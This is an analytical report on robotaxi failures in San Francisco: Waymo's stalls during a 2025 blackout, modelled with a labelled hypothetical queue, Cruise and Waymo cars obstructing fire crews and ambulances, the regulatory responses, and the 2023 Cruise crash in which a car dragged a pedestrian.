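A moderate shortage of staff can leave hundreds of cars stopped, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 800 cars are driving during a blackout, and each moving car meets a dark signal every 3 minutes and asks for help 5% of the time. While all 800 are moving, they make 800 ÷ 3 × 0.05, or about 13.3 requests a minute. Fifteen assistants, each taking 1.5 minutes per request, can clear 10 a minute.

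At first the number of stopped cars grows by about 3.3 a minute. The growth slows because stopped cars don't reach any more signals, so they send no new requests. Once 200 cars have stopped, the 600 still moving send 600 ÷ 3 × 0.05, or 10 requests a minute. The assistants can clear that many, so the backlog levels off.

Each car is then stopped for about 20 minutes. By *Little's law*, the average number of cars in a steady queue equals the rate at which they arrive multiplied by the average time each one spends there. Here that time is 200 cars ÷ 10 cars per minute = 20 minutes, of which the assistant's work takes only 1.5.

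With these invented numbers, the backlog grows from about 80 stopped cars after half an hour to about 130 after an hour, so a manager who judges the problem by the first half hour will underestimate it.

A fairly small change would prevent the standing backlog on average. Twenty assistants could clear 13.3 requests a minute, which matches the demand from all 800 cars. If the cars asked for help 3.75% of the time instead of 5%, they would send only 10 requests a minute, and the original fifteen assistants could keep up. Those fifteen could also keep up at the 5% rate if a blackout affected only 600 cars. Success in smaller outages is therefore weak evidence that a system will cope with a large one, because below the limit waits are short and the staff may seem to have plenty of time.

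The company needs more assistants than the average rate of requests requires, because requests come in bunches. Twenty might arrive in one minute and six in the next. Assistants' idle time in a quiet minute can't be used in a busy one, so each bunch leaves a queue that takes time to clear. Under the usual textbook assumptions about random arrivals and handling times, twenty assistants would still leave about a dozen cars waiting on average. With 24 assistants, about one car would be waiting.

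The example does not reconstruct what happened to Waymo. Waymo says its cars crossed 7,000 dark signals over the whole day, but the example's 800 cars would cross that many in about half an hour. Waymo's staff were overloaded even at the slower rate, so its cars may have asked for help more than 5% of the time, each answer may have taken longer than in the example, or fewer assistants may have been free.

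Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one agent for every 43 cars across all the cities Waymo serves. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Senator Ed Markey questioned seven companies, including Waymo, and none disclosed how often its remote assistants step in. Without that rate, nobody outside Waymo can work out whether 70 agents are enough.

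### Should Waymo have stopped sooner?

Koopman told Fortune that the stall was an "operational management failure", because Waymo could not help so many cars at once. He said that the cars' software did not seem to have failed, and that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars started having trouble.

Waymo answered this at a hearing of the city's Board of Supervisors on March 2, 2026. Sam Cooper, who manages its incident response program, said the company "did not immediately cancel trips that were in progress and pause service" because its protocol is to get riders safely to their destinations, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Waymo also said PG&E's estimates of when power would return had proved too optimistic.

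Koopman's criticism seems right, at least about new bookings, and the city's earlier reports strengthen it. Cooper's reason applies to passengers who were already in a car. Waymo could have let them finish their trips and stopped taking new bookings at 5 p.m., when the requests surged. It suspended service 55 minutes later, by which time more than 100 cars would have stopped in the invented example. Waiting had some justification, because parts of the Muni and regional rail systems were shut down and people needed other ways to get home, and by Waymo's account the cars had coped for hours.

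The two sides also disagree about whether Waymo should have anticipated the problem. Waymo called the blackout a novel challenge, but Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, told Axios that it was "not an edge case" because California loses power all the time. Dark traffic lights are routine. A blackout across a third of the city is much rarer, but a company can use its own records of smaller outages to calculate in advance how many requests for help one would produce.

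Smith noticed pictures of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. A resident of the Mission District told Fortune that five Waymo cars were crowding the intersection outside his apartment. An assistant can't free a boxed-in car until the car in front of it has moved. Smith argues that staff may need to free cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. He also says that robotaxi companies generally have inadequate systems for sorting and assigning requests when there are too many, and that this can cause "spiraling delays" beyond those caused by a lack of staff.

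In the queue example, if a third of the answers went to cars that were boxed in and had to ask again later (also an invented figure), the fifteen assistants would free only 6.7 cars a minute instead of 10. The backlog would level off near 400 cars instead of 200, and each car would be stopped for about an hour instead of 20 minutes. Answering the requests in a better order would avoid this without more staff.

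### What Waymo changed

Waymo says it now has an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals, so that it can respond sooner. It can also mark a region as blacked out, so that the cars there have more context and send fewer requests. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, said at the March hearing that cars told of a regionwide outage "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark signals.

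This change reduces the number of requests without adding assistants. It should work well in another blackout, since a car that doesn't request a check can't get stuck waiting for one. But Waymo introduced the checks for safety, and a car that crosses without one relies entirely on its own software at an intersection where other drivers may ignore the four-way rule or a police officer may be waving traffic through. If the assistants often caught mistakes, the reduction in stalls comes with a higher risk of collisions, but little is lost if they almost always approved what the cars proposed. The 7,000 crossings don't show how often assistants caught mistakes, because Waymo did not say how many of the crossings a human had confirmed.

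The change also deals only with dark traffic lights. After an earthquake, cars would request help with rubble, closed streets and crowds, and marking the region as blacked out would not resolve those requests. To handle them, Waymo would need more assistants, a better way to prioritize requests, or fewer cars on the road. In *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, a Reuters article carried by Insurance Journal, Cummings said the federal government should make sure companies have backup remote staff for catastrophic failures.

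At the hearing, Waymo said it had created a kind of triage system for operational problems, which partly addresses Smith's point, and had given its hotline staff more training. According to the Transportation Authority, the company would not say when it would increase its capacity to respond. Cooper admitted the company "did not perform well" in communicating with the city, as KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports, and said it now keeps a line open during large events. In its January filing, Waymo had told the CPUC that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue for the commission's new rules to address.

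In May 2026, while reviewing Waymo's request to expand its service in California, the CPUC's staff asked for the company's procedures for keeping riders safe during operational disruptions. Waymo described its incident response teams, its measures to limit disruption and its messages to riders. San Diego's transit agency had protested against the expansion, citing the blackout and the danger that stalled cars would block its trolley tracks. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) records that the staff rejected the protest as outside the scope of their review, because the DMV oversees road safety, and approved the expansion in August.

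### Cars that ran out of charge

Answering requests for help faster doesn't help a car that can no longer move. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that dozens of Waymo cars stalled in gridlock after the fireworks at the Golden Gate Bridge on July 4, 2026, and that crews had to tow several that had run out of charge. One resident said he sat in traffic for two hours.

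Waymo employees and local authorities took several hours to get into the jam and clear the cars, according to *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026). Trock blames the dead batteries for much of the gridlock, but large crowds were leaving at the same time and would have caused heavy traffic anyway. It is unclear how many of the stalled cars had run out of charge and how many were stuck behind others.

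An electric robotaxi uses power for its sensors, computers and air conditioning even while it stands still, so a long enough jam can drain its battery and leave it needing a tow truck. A remote assistant can answer a request in a minute or two, but a field crew may spend much of an evening on one or two cars. During a blackout like the one in December, the depots might also have no power to charge the cars.

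## Robotaxis in the way of fire crews and ambulances

A stalled robotaxi that blocks a fire engine or an ambulance delays help for whoever called. San Francisco's fire crews reported dozens of such encounters in 2022 and 2023, and in July 2026 NHTSA told developers of driverless cars that it had identified a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency crews.

Accounts of these encounters often treat two different failures as one. In an *intrusion*, a car drives into an emergency scene because its driving system fails to recognize the hoses, warning tape or people in front of it. In a *blockage*, a car stops where a crew needs to drive or work, and stays there. An intrusion is a mistake in ordinary driving that a better fallback would not prevent, so only blockages are direct evidence on whether a minimal risk maneuver can do harm.

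A robotaxi that blocks a fire crew or ambulance may have stopped to give way after detecting flashing lights, rather than as a fallback. The reason a car stopped is rarely clear from crews' reports.

Cruise and the city disagreed about how to judge these stops. In its *Protest of Cruise LLC Tier 2 Advice Letter (0002)* (2023), SFMTA objected to Cruise's plans to expand and listed 92 unplanned stops that people had reported to the city between late May and December 2022. The list included cars that had reached a minimal risk condition in a traffic lane but not those parked at the curb. According to SFMTA, Cruise considered such stops an appropriate and safe response. SFMTA replied that avoiding a crash does not show that a car performed safely if its own driving created the danger. SFMTA's point about crashes is fair, but a car that stops in front of a fire engine can also do harm when there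 is no risk of a crash.

### The fire department's record

The most detailed evidence is the San Francisco Fire Department's *Unusual Occurrence* (2023), a file of reports that crews wrote between April 2022 and August 21, 2023. Excluding duplicates, it covers about 68 incidents, three of them in 2022. Cruise cars were involved in 46 and Waymo cars in 21, and one report does not name the company.

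In about 52 of the 68 cases, a stopped robotaxi was in a crew's way. About half of these stops affected crews traveling to or from a call or using their own station. In the other half, the car stopped at or beside a scene where a crew was already working, sometimes after driving into it. In the remaining 16 or so cases, the main problem was a moving car that ran over a hose, drove through tape or nearly hit someone. These figures are approximate because several cases fit more than one group.

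On August 7, 2023, city officials presented the fire, police and transportation departments' case to the CPUC. Their presentation, *CPUC Status Conference* (Nicholson, Luttropp and colleagues, 2023), similarly sorted the fire department's reports into "stops", which blocked a route or a station, and "driving", which included intrusions and near misses. It did not give a number for each type.

Published totals differ mainly because they cover different periods. SFMTA's *San Francisco's Comments on the Draft Resolution* (2023) cited 18 written fire department reports by the end of May. Nicholson and colleagues cited about 50 for 2023, and Mission Local (2023) reported about 55 a few days later. A much larger figure of almost 600 covers every kind of incident the city had heard about since driverless service began, including blocked traffic and buses.

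The fire department's reports became much more frequent from late April 2023, but part of the increase came from better record-keeping, so the reports cannot show how fast the problem was growing. On April 26, after crews had reported several incidents in a day, a senior officer wrote that many more were going unreported and told battalion chiefs to make sure crews wrote them up. In June the department introduced a separate form for these reports, titled "Autonomous Vehicle Incident".

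### Five encounters

In the best-known case, in January 2023, a driverless Cruise car drove into an active fire scene and approached the hoses on the ground. Firefighters stopped it only after banging on the hood and smashing a front window, according to SFMTA. SFMTA's May filing dates the incident to January 23, but an earlier city letter quoted in Highways News' *San Francisco officials warn of safety dangers caused by driverless vehicles* dates it to January 21. The fire department's file has no report of the broken window, so it is not a complete record even of serious incidents.

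The earliest report in the file describes a blockage at 4:06 a.m. on April 5, 2022. Engine 12 was on its way to a fire when it came up behind a garbage truck stopped in its lane. The officer wrote that he would normally have gone around the truck, but a Cruise car coming the other way stopped right beside it and left no room to pass. The engine could not move until the garbage truck's driver came running and moved the truck. The truck caused half of the blockage, but it had a driver who could see the engine and respond.

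On June 5, 2023, a Waymo car stopped in front of the engine bay at Station 2 just as the crew received an urgent medical call. The passenger got out and walked away. An officer climbed into the car and told a remote employee to move it, which took over two minutes. Two days later, another Waymo car blocked the same bay for more than eight minutes, and the engine could not respond to a medical call.

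On July 14, Truck 5 arrived at an apartment building on Post Street where fire was coming out of a top-floor window. A Cruise car stopped in the middle of the lanes with its hazard lights on blocked both places where the truck could have raised its main ladder. The crew waited 30 seconds, then moved to the far side of the street and started work without that ladder. The car drove off once the truck was out of the way.

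The car on Post Street had its hazard lights on and appeared to have reached a minimal risk condition. If it drove off without human help, though, its stop was only temporary in ISO's terms, perhaps to give way to the truck, but that distinction would not have made people waiting for the ladder any safer.

An incident on Silver Avenue on August 21 combined both failures. A Cruise car ran over a hose at a vehicle fire and stopped just short of the fire engine. While the crew was finishing, the car drove around the corner, stopped about 50 feet away with its hazard lights on, and blocked the side street until a technician arrived. The crew estimated the total time at about 45 minutes. The second stop fits the description of a fallback better than the one on Post Street, because the car did not start moving again on its own.

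### When the engine's own lights hold the car in place

Several reports suggest that flashing lights kept robotaxis from moving. When a Cruise car stopped outside Station 12 on August 21, the crew of Truck 12 had to turn off all the truck's lights before the car would leave, which delayed their response to a building alarm. On June 15, the crew of Engine 25 switched off the engine's lights to get a Waymo car ahead of them to move, because it had stopped on a freeway and they considered that a great hazard.

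If a car stops on a narrow street and waits for an emergency vehicle to pass, the emergency vehicle can't get by and both are stuck. Human drivers usually solve this by backing up or turning into a driveway. A robotaxi needs to detect that it is blocking the way and then find somewhere to go.

Turning off emergency lights to get a robotaxi to move is a poor workaround because the lights protect people. On August 6, a Cruise car tried to drive through a crash scene where a crew was treating an injured police officer and another driver. To let the car turn away, a police officer switched off the warning lights and moved the patrol car that was shielding the scene. The workaround also sometimes fails. On August 11, Truck 12's crew turned off its lights behind a Cruise car on Parnassus Avenue, but the car didn't move, and the truck drove over construction cones to get past.

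### Why a crew cannot simply move the car

A firefighter can wave or shout at a human driver, who will usually understand within seconds. With a robotaxi, the crew has to reach a remote employee through the car's intercom or by phone. Someone knocks on the window and waits for it to open, which took several minutes in one case on Mission Street. They then have to explain the situation to the employee, who may see only part of it through the car's cameras.

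The company's employee may not be able to move the car. On May 9, 2023, a Waymo car stopped behind Truck 5 as it backed into its station. The attendant could not reverse the car and told the officer that he could not move it either. They would have to wait for somebody from Waymo to arrive, so the truck drove around the block. On June 24, Waymo's staff could not reverse a car that was facing Engine 1 in a narrow street. While the crew was dealing with it, a call came in for an unconscious person with abnormal breathing, and the engine had to back out and take another route.

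Firefighters cannot count on being able to drive the car away themselves either. After a medical call on April 29, a Waymo representative refused to let firefighters move a car blocking a narrow road and said a technician had to come. On June 19, a Cruise car trapped Engine 29 outside Cruise's parking lot. Workers in the lot said they could not move the car and that somebody had to come from the main campus. The crew waited more than ten minutes and got out only after another fire truck made room.

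Manual control worked at least once. On August 5, at the Legion of Honor museum, a Waymo car stopped between a burning car and the fire engine, and firefighters had to carry a charged hose around it. Crew members got into the Waymo, switched it to manual mode and drove it away. The report gives Waymo's response time as 25 minutes, so the crew saved a good deal of time by moving the car themselves.

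Waymo told the CPUC that it had trained more than 900 members of San Francisco's police and fire departments. Nicholson and colleagues replied that the training did not address current problems and that separate courses for each company were a burden. Better training could help a crew find the right phone number or switch a car to manual mode faster, but it would not help when the company refuses permission or its remote staff cannot reverse the car. Nicholson and colleagues reported that both companies cited errors by their own remote advisers when the city reviewed sample incidents with them.

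Even when a remote adviser answers quickly, a crew member has to stop other work to talk about the car. At a fire on 19th Avenue in July, the crew of Engine 40 reported that they could not disable a Cruise car behind them because they had to fight the fire. Police and traffic officers have a similar problem because they cannot safely leave an intersection to talk to a remote adviser about one vehicle.

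### What a minute costs

Nicholson and colleagues told the CPUC that a fire can double in size in one minute. In June 2023, a stopped Waymo car delayed Rescue 2 for four minutes on the way to a medical call. A fire that doubled every minute for that long would become 16 times as large. Real fires don't sustain that pace because they run short of fuel or air, but an early delay can still let a fire spread beyond one room.

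In a heart attack, a blocked artery deprives part of the heart muscle of blood, and more of the muscle dies the longer the patient waits for treatment. A cardiac arrest is more urgent because the heart has stopped pumping, and the patient needs chest compressions and usually a defibrillator within minutes.

A robotaxi can also delay a fire crew after it has arrived. Ladders slide out of the back of a fire truck, so a car that stops close behind can keep the crew from removing them. Crews reported this on two consecutive days in August 2023, when Cruise cars stopped about ten feet behind one truck and six feet behind another.

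Many of the recorded delays had no consequences. On May 4, a driverless car kept Engine 36 from leaving its station, but the alarm concerned a dumpster fire that another crew was already handling. In April, a Cruise car near Geary Boulevard blocked a supply engine responding to a false alarm. Crews cannot know when they set out whether a delay will matter, so they have to treat every delay as though it might. A growing fleet would make it more likely that a delay eventually has serious consequences.

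### The vote of August 10, 2023

The CPUC questioned Cruise, Waymo and the city about stopped cars and emergency crews three days before it voted on whether the companies could expand. The city could not say how many unexpected stops there had been, because the companies did not disclose the figure. Fire Chief Jeanine Nicholson told the commission that it was not her department's "job to babysit their vehicles", as SFist (2023) reported.

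Nicholson and colleagues argued that driverless cars were "not ready to scale in San Francisco". They wanted the cars to obey crews' directions immediately, recognize cones and caution tape better, and stay out of emergency zones marked on a digital map. They also wanted the commission to let fleets grow in steps, based on measured performance. SFMTA had suggested in January that fleets grow to 100, then 200, then 400 cars.

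Waymo pointed to its training program, a phone line for first responders and direct communication with emergency dispatchers. Cruise presented its training videos and the plan it files with the DMV for dealing with police and fire crews. Willie Brown, a former mayor and paid Cruise adviser, was blunter, saying that the police and fire departments know how to reach people whatever the traffic "and they ought to live with that" (SFist, 2023). Crews are used to traffic, but drivers in ordinary traffic can respond to them.

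According to SFMTA, the CPUC's draft approval for Cruise acknowledged that interference with emergency scenes was hazardous to crews and people nearby. The commission's staff still recommended approval because Cruise's passenger safety plan was complete and seemed reasonable, and because the company had reported only five collisions and no injuries under its permit. They also cited the DMV's role in authorizing automated driving. SFMTA replied that the commission had its own legal duty to protect the public, including people outside the cars.

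On August 10 the commission approved both companies' requests, allowing Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides across the city at any hour, with no limit on fleet size. When SFMTA asked the commission to reconsider, it complained that the approvals did not require the companies to report when their cars interfered with street traffic. The evening after the approvals, Cruise cars stalled in North Beach. In KTVU's *Robotaxis under fire for stopping dead in San Francisco*, Koopman said the commission had given the companies "a pass" on the danger of blocking ambulances and fire trucks.

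Neither side could show whether robotaxis obstructed emergency crews more often than human drivers did. According to the county transportation authority (SFCTA 2023), driverless cars had driven about 3 million miles in the city for Cruise and 1 million for Waymo. The 68 fire department incidents therefore amount to roughly one per 59,000 miles. All vehicles in San Francisco together drive about 6 million miles a day, so at the same rate they would produce about 100 such incidents every day.

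The department had no count of obstructions by human drivers to compare with that number. Crews do not normally write a report when someone double-parks or is slow to pull over, and they left some robotaxi incidents unreported too. Human drivers may get in the way at least as often, but 100 incidents a day like those in the file, some lasting ten minutes or more, would be hard to overlook. A useful comparison would include the minutes lost as well as the number of encounters.

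SFMTA estimated that Cruise had 506 injury crashes per 100 million miles between June and November 2022, about 6.3 times the national rate of 80 injuries. However, Cruise's figure was based on only four crashes, and the national average includes highways, which have fewer crashes per mile than crowded city streets. The estimate casts doubt on the claim of a good safety record, but it does not measure how often the cars delayed emergency crews.

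In California, a human driver who fails to yield to an emergency vehicle can face a $490 penalty and a point on their license, according to Nicholson and colleagues. SFMTA said in 2023 that state law gave officers no way to issue a ticket for a moving violation when a car had no driver.

### The ambulance on Harrison Street

Four days after the vote, on the night of August 14, an ambulance went to 7th and Harrison streets, where a vehicle had hit a pedestrian. The pedestrian had life-threatening injuries and died in the hospital 20 to 30 minutes after arriving. The reports do not suggest that a robotaxi hit the pedestrian. The dispute is over whether two Cruise cars delayed the ambulance's departure, and whether any delay contributed to the death.

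The fire department bases its case on two reports from the ambulance crew. The patient was lying in the two left lanes of Harrison Street, which has four one-way lanes, and a police car and a fire engine shielded the scene. According to the second report, two motionless Cruise cars occupied the two right lanes while the crew was loading the patient. Police officers tried to take manual control of the cars and failed. The crew then had to find an officer to move the police car before the ambulance could leave. According to both reports, the delay contributed to a poor outcome for the patient.

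Cruise denied that its cars had impeded the ambulance. In a public statement, it said one car had left when the light turned green and the other had stopped to yield to the responders. It said that traffic, including another ambulance, had continued to pass to the right of the stopped car, and that the patient's ambulance left as soon as the patient was on board.

In both accounts, at least one Cruise car stopped in a lane near the scene, but the accounts differ on whether the rightmost lane was free when the ambulance was ready to leave. The crew members were there and wrote their first report within a day, but they were busy with a dying patient and may not have noticed a gap opening. Cruise could use its car's records, but it had a strong commercial interest in the outcome. Time-stamped video of the whole street would resolve the conflict if it also showed when the patient was aboard.

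Even if the crew's account is accurate, it does not establish that the stop contributed to the death. The first report describes the delay as harmful "no matter how minimal" but does not give its length, and on August 16 a department official said staff were still trying to find out. When the crew examined the patient, they found deep unconsciousness, gasping breaths and no pulse at the wrists or ankles. The patient died of severe blunt-force injuries and might well have died without any delay. The police car also blocked a way out, although an officer was there to move it.

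Ambulance staff had reason to believe that stopped robotaxis were in their way during a critical call, and they said the police could not move them. It is unproven that this reduced the patient's chance of survival, so the case is weak evidence that a robotaxi stop caused a death. It is still relevant to the design of such stops if Cruise's explanation for the stop is correct, because the car would then have yielded in the lane as its developers intended.

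### A collision and a smaller fleet

On August 17, a Cruise car collided with a fire truck that was responding to an emergency at Turk and Polk streets. One passenger was injured, according to The San Francisco Standard (2023). Another Cruise car collided with a private car the same day. The next day, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its San Francisco fleet while the agency investigated. SFCTA attributes the request to malfunctions and safety incidents, while The San Francisco Standard connects it to the fire truck collision.

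The Cruise car and the fire truck collided while the truck was on its way to an emergency. Lists of robotaxis obstructing firefighters often include the collision, but it was a different kind of failure from a stalled car delaying a crew. It is evidence of how Cruise's cars responded to approaching fire trucks, but it is little evidence of whether they stopped or pulled over safely when they could not continue driving.

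The DMV made its request eight days after the CPUC approved expansion without a limit on fleet size. The CPUC had relied mainly on a passenger safety plan, while the DMV was responding to incidents on the street.

### NHTSA's letter of July 2026

Three years later, the federal regulator, NHTSA (2026), described many of the same problems in a letter to driverless car developers dated July 8, 2026. It said it had documented multiple cases over the previous several months in which cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. The agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, wrote that emergency scenes were not rare "edge cases" and that a car that could not deal safely with first responders was a danger to the public.

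Morrison used the term "functional insufficiency" for the inability to detect such situations and respond appropriately. In safety engineering, this means that a system's design or performance falls short of its task even though no part has broken. The term fits intrusions well, since a car with working cameras may still not recognize a fire scene. It also fits some blockages, but there the car may lack a different ability. It may recognize the fire engine and stop for it as intended, but have no adequate way to clear the engine's path.

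Better recognition of emergency scenes would keep more cars away from hoses and tape. But if a car's only response to a scene is to stop, better recognition could also cause more blockages, because the car would stop at scenes it used to miss. Developers also need to teach cars to turn away early, back up when a crew needs the road, and follow directions from people on the street.

NHTSA asked developers to focus their resources on the problem and said it would schedule meetings by the end of July to hear their solutions. It warned that it would use its enforcement powers against companies that did not address significant safety concerns. Neither the agency nor the developers appear to have published an account of those meetings, so the companies' proposals are unclear. NHTSA also said in *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers* that it had begun work on performance standards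 for automated vehicles and on its first major safety guidance for their developers since 2017.

The letter gives no number of incidents and names no company, so the "clear pattern" is hard for outsiders to assess. A Reuters report by Shepardson mentions one possible example. In late May 2026, according to local media, a Waymo car in Dallas partly blocked the route of fire trucks heading to a burning apartment building. Waymo cars also held up fire crews and an ambulance during San Francisco's blackout in December 2025.

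At least one more encounter followed the letter. On September 14, 2026, an empty Waymo car and an Austin fire engine ended up in a standoff as the engine, with its emergency lights flashing, tried to enter a hotel driveway. AutoSpies, a car news site, attributes video of the standoff to a hotel guest, David Munoz. The site does not report how long the standoff lasted, what the emergency was, or whether anyone was harmed.

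## How a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian while pulling over

On October 2, 2023, about six weeks after the DMV asked Cruise to halve its San Francisco fleet, a car threw a woman into the lane of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her, stopped with her underneath, and then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*.

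Most of what outsiders know about the crash comes from Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise hired to find the technical causes. Cruise (2024) filed Exponent's report with the CPUC, along with a longer one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which investigated how the company had dealt with regulators. Exponent inspected the car and reviewed its recorded data frame by frame, but relied on Cruise for most of its evidence. The public copy of its report omits whole pages to protect business secrets. Koopman combined the two reports into one timeline and drew harsher conclusions. He had no access to the underlying data, and he recommends assuming that both reports present Cruise as favorably as possible.

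### The collision with the Nissan

At about 9:29 p.m., the Cruise car and a Nissan Sentra with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light where Cyril Magnin Street meets Market Street. The Cruise car was empty and in the right lane. After the light turned green, a pedestrian stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of Market Street against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way.

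The Nissan hit her at about 21.7 mph without braking. It carried her on its hood and roof for 1.7 seconds before she fell into the path of the Cruise car. The Nissan's driver stopped, then fled. According to Quinn Emanuel, the police cited both the driver and the pedestrian for traffic violations and considered the driver "most at fault".

### From the impact to the final stop

The times below are in seconds from when the Cruise car first touched the pedestrian, with negative numbers for events before the impact. They come from Exponent, except the time remote staff connected, which Koopman inferred from Quinn Emanuel's report.

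| Seconds from impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian steps into the crosswalk |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, when the car is about 21.5 feet from where it will hit her |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car's driving system commands braking and steering at 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The front bumper hits her at 18.6 mph |
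| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car reaches a standstill |
| 1.83 | It starts moving again |
| 3.8 | Its traction control activates |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect to the car |
| 5.8 | The car enters a degraded mode and begins its last stop |
| 8.8 | It comes to its final rest |

The car first stopped for about 0.05 seconds. It then pulled over, moving 20 feet in seven seconds. It reached 7.7 mph but averaged only 2 mph, so it was near its peak speed only briefly.

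When the car stopped, the woman was mostly under its rear, with a tire on at least one of her legs. The stop could still count as a minimal risk condition under SAE International's definition.

### Why the car moved again

Exponent found no fault in the car's sensors, computers, other hardware or software that could have contributed to the crash. The car had flagged its right front camera for recalibration that morning, but technicians had cleaned the sensors and confirmed with tests that the problem was gone. The car acted as it did because of how its driving system classified the collision, what its map contained, and what Cruise had programmed it to do next.

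When a Cruise car detected a collision, its software estimated its severity and chose a response. The estimate depended partly on what the car had hit and whether the impact was at the front, rear or side. A frontal impact with the pedestrian should have led to an emergency stop. The software instead registered a side impact, which it rated as less severe. The prescribed response was an "outermost lane stop", in which the car moves to the lane nearest the edge of the road and stops. Exponent considers this misclassification the root cause of the second movement.

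The software made this mistake because it determined the location of the impact from where it had last tracked objects near the car. A *track* is the system's running record of one object's position and movement. The car started tracking the pedestrian 38 seconds before the impact but lost the track about two seconds before it, after the Nissan had hit her. It then recognized her only intermittently, and the last time was 0.3 seconds before the impact. It braked because it detected something in the road ahead, although it no longer had a reliable track of a person there.

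The woman was so close to the front of the car that only one raised leg, bent outward toward the next lane, was visible to its lidar sensors. The track used by the collision software therefore placed her beside the car when she was in front of it.

Exponent's findings show that the software's failure to recognize her as a pedestrian did not affect how the car responded. After a collision, Cruise's software treated everything other than a motor vehicle or similarly large object, including debris, as a *vulnerable road user*, meaning a person outside a vehicle. The car therefore pulled over under a rule that applied to collisions with people. It would have done the same if the software had correctly labeled her a pedestrian but still had her location wrong.

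#### The error in the map

The car was already in the outermost lane, with only a bike lane behind a row of flexible posts to its right, so it could have made an outermost lane stop without driving any further. But its *semantic map*, which labels features such as lanes and their edges, had the wrong label for the edge of the car's lane. The driving system did not accept the car's location as a place to stop, so the car set off to find another.

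The car was on the correct part of the road, but the map described that part wrongly. Fox Business described this as an error about the car's location, which is slightly misleading because Exponent does not report that the car miscalculated its position.

In a blog post about the findings, Cruise said the mapping error was "not a leading cause" of the pull-over. Exponent also ranks it below the side-impact classification, calling it a contributing factor. That ranking seems to understate the error's role. The classification explains why the car chose an outermost lane stop, but by Exponent's account the car already met the location requirement for that kind of stop. With a correct map, it might have stayed where it was despite misjudging the impact. However, the public copy of the report leaves out most of the criteria for an acceptable stopping place, so something else might still have made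 the car move.

#### The rule that called for a pull-over

Even with both errors corrected, the rule of pulling over after a side impact would still have been risky. A cyclist who hits the side of a car can fall in front of its rear wheel, so moving may be unsafe even when the car correctly identifies the impact. Cruise designed the maneuver to get its cars away from active traffic after a triggering event. That makes sense if another car has scraped a door, but much less sense if the collision may have involved a person whose position is unknown.

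In his published notes on the Quinn Emanuel report, Dan Luu transcribed internal Cruise messages that appear in the report only as images. In notes from a meeting the morning after the crash, Matthew Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, explained why the car had moved: "Detected as a minor collision, so design response is a permissible lane pullover." By that account, Cruise had designed the car to pull over after a collision its software rated as minor.

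Koopman emphasizes this design more than the misclassification. He calls it a poor approach to safety to let a car decide on its own to move after hitting what it presumes is a person. He thinks the car should at least have needed an instruction from a remote human. He also suspects that criticism of earlier stalls encouraged Cruise to get its cars out of the way quickly, though neither report shows this.

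Exponent is right that a correct classification would have led to a different maneuver. Koopman's point matters more for preventing a similar crash, because impacts at close range will often block the sensors needed to classify them. A car that stays put until someone has located the person does not depend on classifying the impact correctly.

### What the camera recorded during the drag

A wide-angle camera on the car's left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop. The driving system briefly detected her legs while she was under the car, but it did not classify them as part of a person or track them. Nothing in Exponent's account suggests that the detection influenced what the car did. The pages that might explain why are missing from the public copy.

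The system also failed to use what it had recorded a few seconds earlier. It had tracked a pedestrian until a car hit her in the next lane, then lost her and registered a collision of its own. Koopman argues that these events should have indicated that she was probably still close by, even though the system was no longer tracking her.

A lost track often has a harmless explanation, such as a pedestrian walking behind a parked van. A robotaxi that stopped for every lost track could hardly drive in a city. But a track that ends beside the car just before the car hits something is much rarer and more alarming. The driving system could keep the car stopped when this happens, which would require no new sensor and add very few stops.

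### What the remote staff could do

Cruise's remote assistants in Arizona could not have prevented the dragging, because the car began to pull over without waiting for them. According to Koopman's reconstruction, they connected within five seconds of the impact, and by then the car had been dragging the woman for up to three seconds.

There is little evidence of what the remote team saw. Cruise interviewed members of the team about ten days after the crash. According to the interviewer's notes, one said, "You could see and hear the bumps," and another saw that the car "was already pulling over to the side". Quinn Emanuel learned of these two people only after Cruise had laid off much of its staff. One declined an interview and the other did not respond.

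Cruise's chief operating officer, Gil West, gave a different sequence of events the morning after the crash. In a message transcribed by Luu, he told other executives that the car had moved one to two vehicle lengths "before RA [remote assistance] connection", but he was relaying what someone had reported at a meeting. On October 16, Cruise told the DMV that remote assistance was connected when the car moved forward and that staff intervened only after its final stop. The later account fits the interview notes better, so the remote staff were probably connected for at least part of the drag, perhaps watching slightly delayed video.

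Even so, the remote assistants had almost no time to act. If they connected at five seconds, the car entered the degraded mode that stopped it 0.8 seconds later. Exponent cites research in which attentive drivers took 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to respond even to a hazard they expected, and a remote assistant would first have had to make sense of an unfamiliar scene on a screen. A longer pause before the car moved would have helped, but a faster connection would have made little difference.

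The remote link was useful once the car had stopped. Emergency crews used it to tell a Cruise remote assistant several times to keep the car parked, and the car stayed in place while firefighters freed the woman with heavy rescue tools. However, Koopman found no sign that anyone at Cruise had called emergency services. A bystander had called about two minutes after the crash. Koopman also argues that Cruise had removed safety drivers too early, and that one on board could have prevented the drag. A driver would have felt the impact and could have kept the car from moving without waiting for a connection.

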